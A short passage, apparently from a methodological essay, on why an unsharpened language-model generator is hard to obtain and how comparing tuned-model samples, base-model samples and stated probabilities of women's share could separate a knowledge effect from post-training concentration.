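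An unsharpened generator is also hard to obtain. Sampling a tuned model at a temperature of 1 doesn't undo any concentration from post-training, and a base model may not follow the instructions that the people received. Researchers could sample from both models and also ask the tuned model for its probabilities. If all three estimates of women's share were close to 35%, the finding about the knowledge effect would be fairly secure, but if they ranged from 20% to 50%, the experiment would not have separated the two effects.
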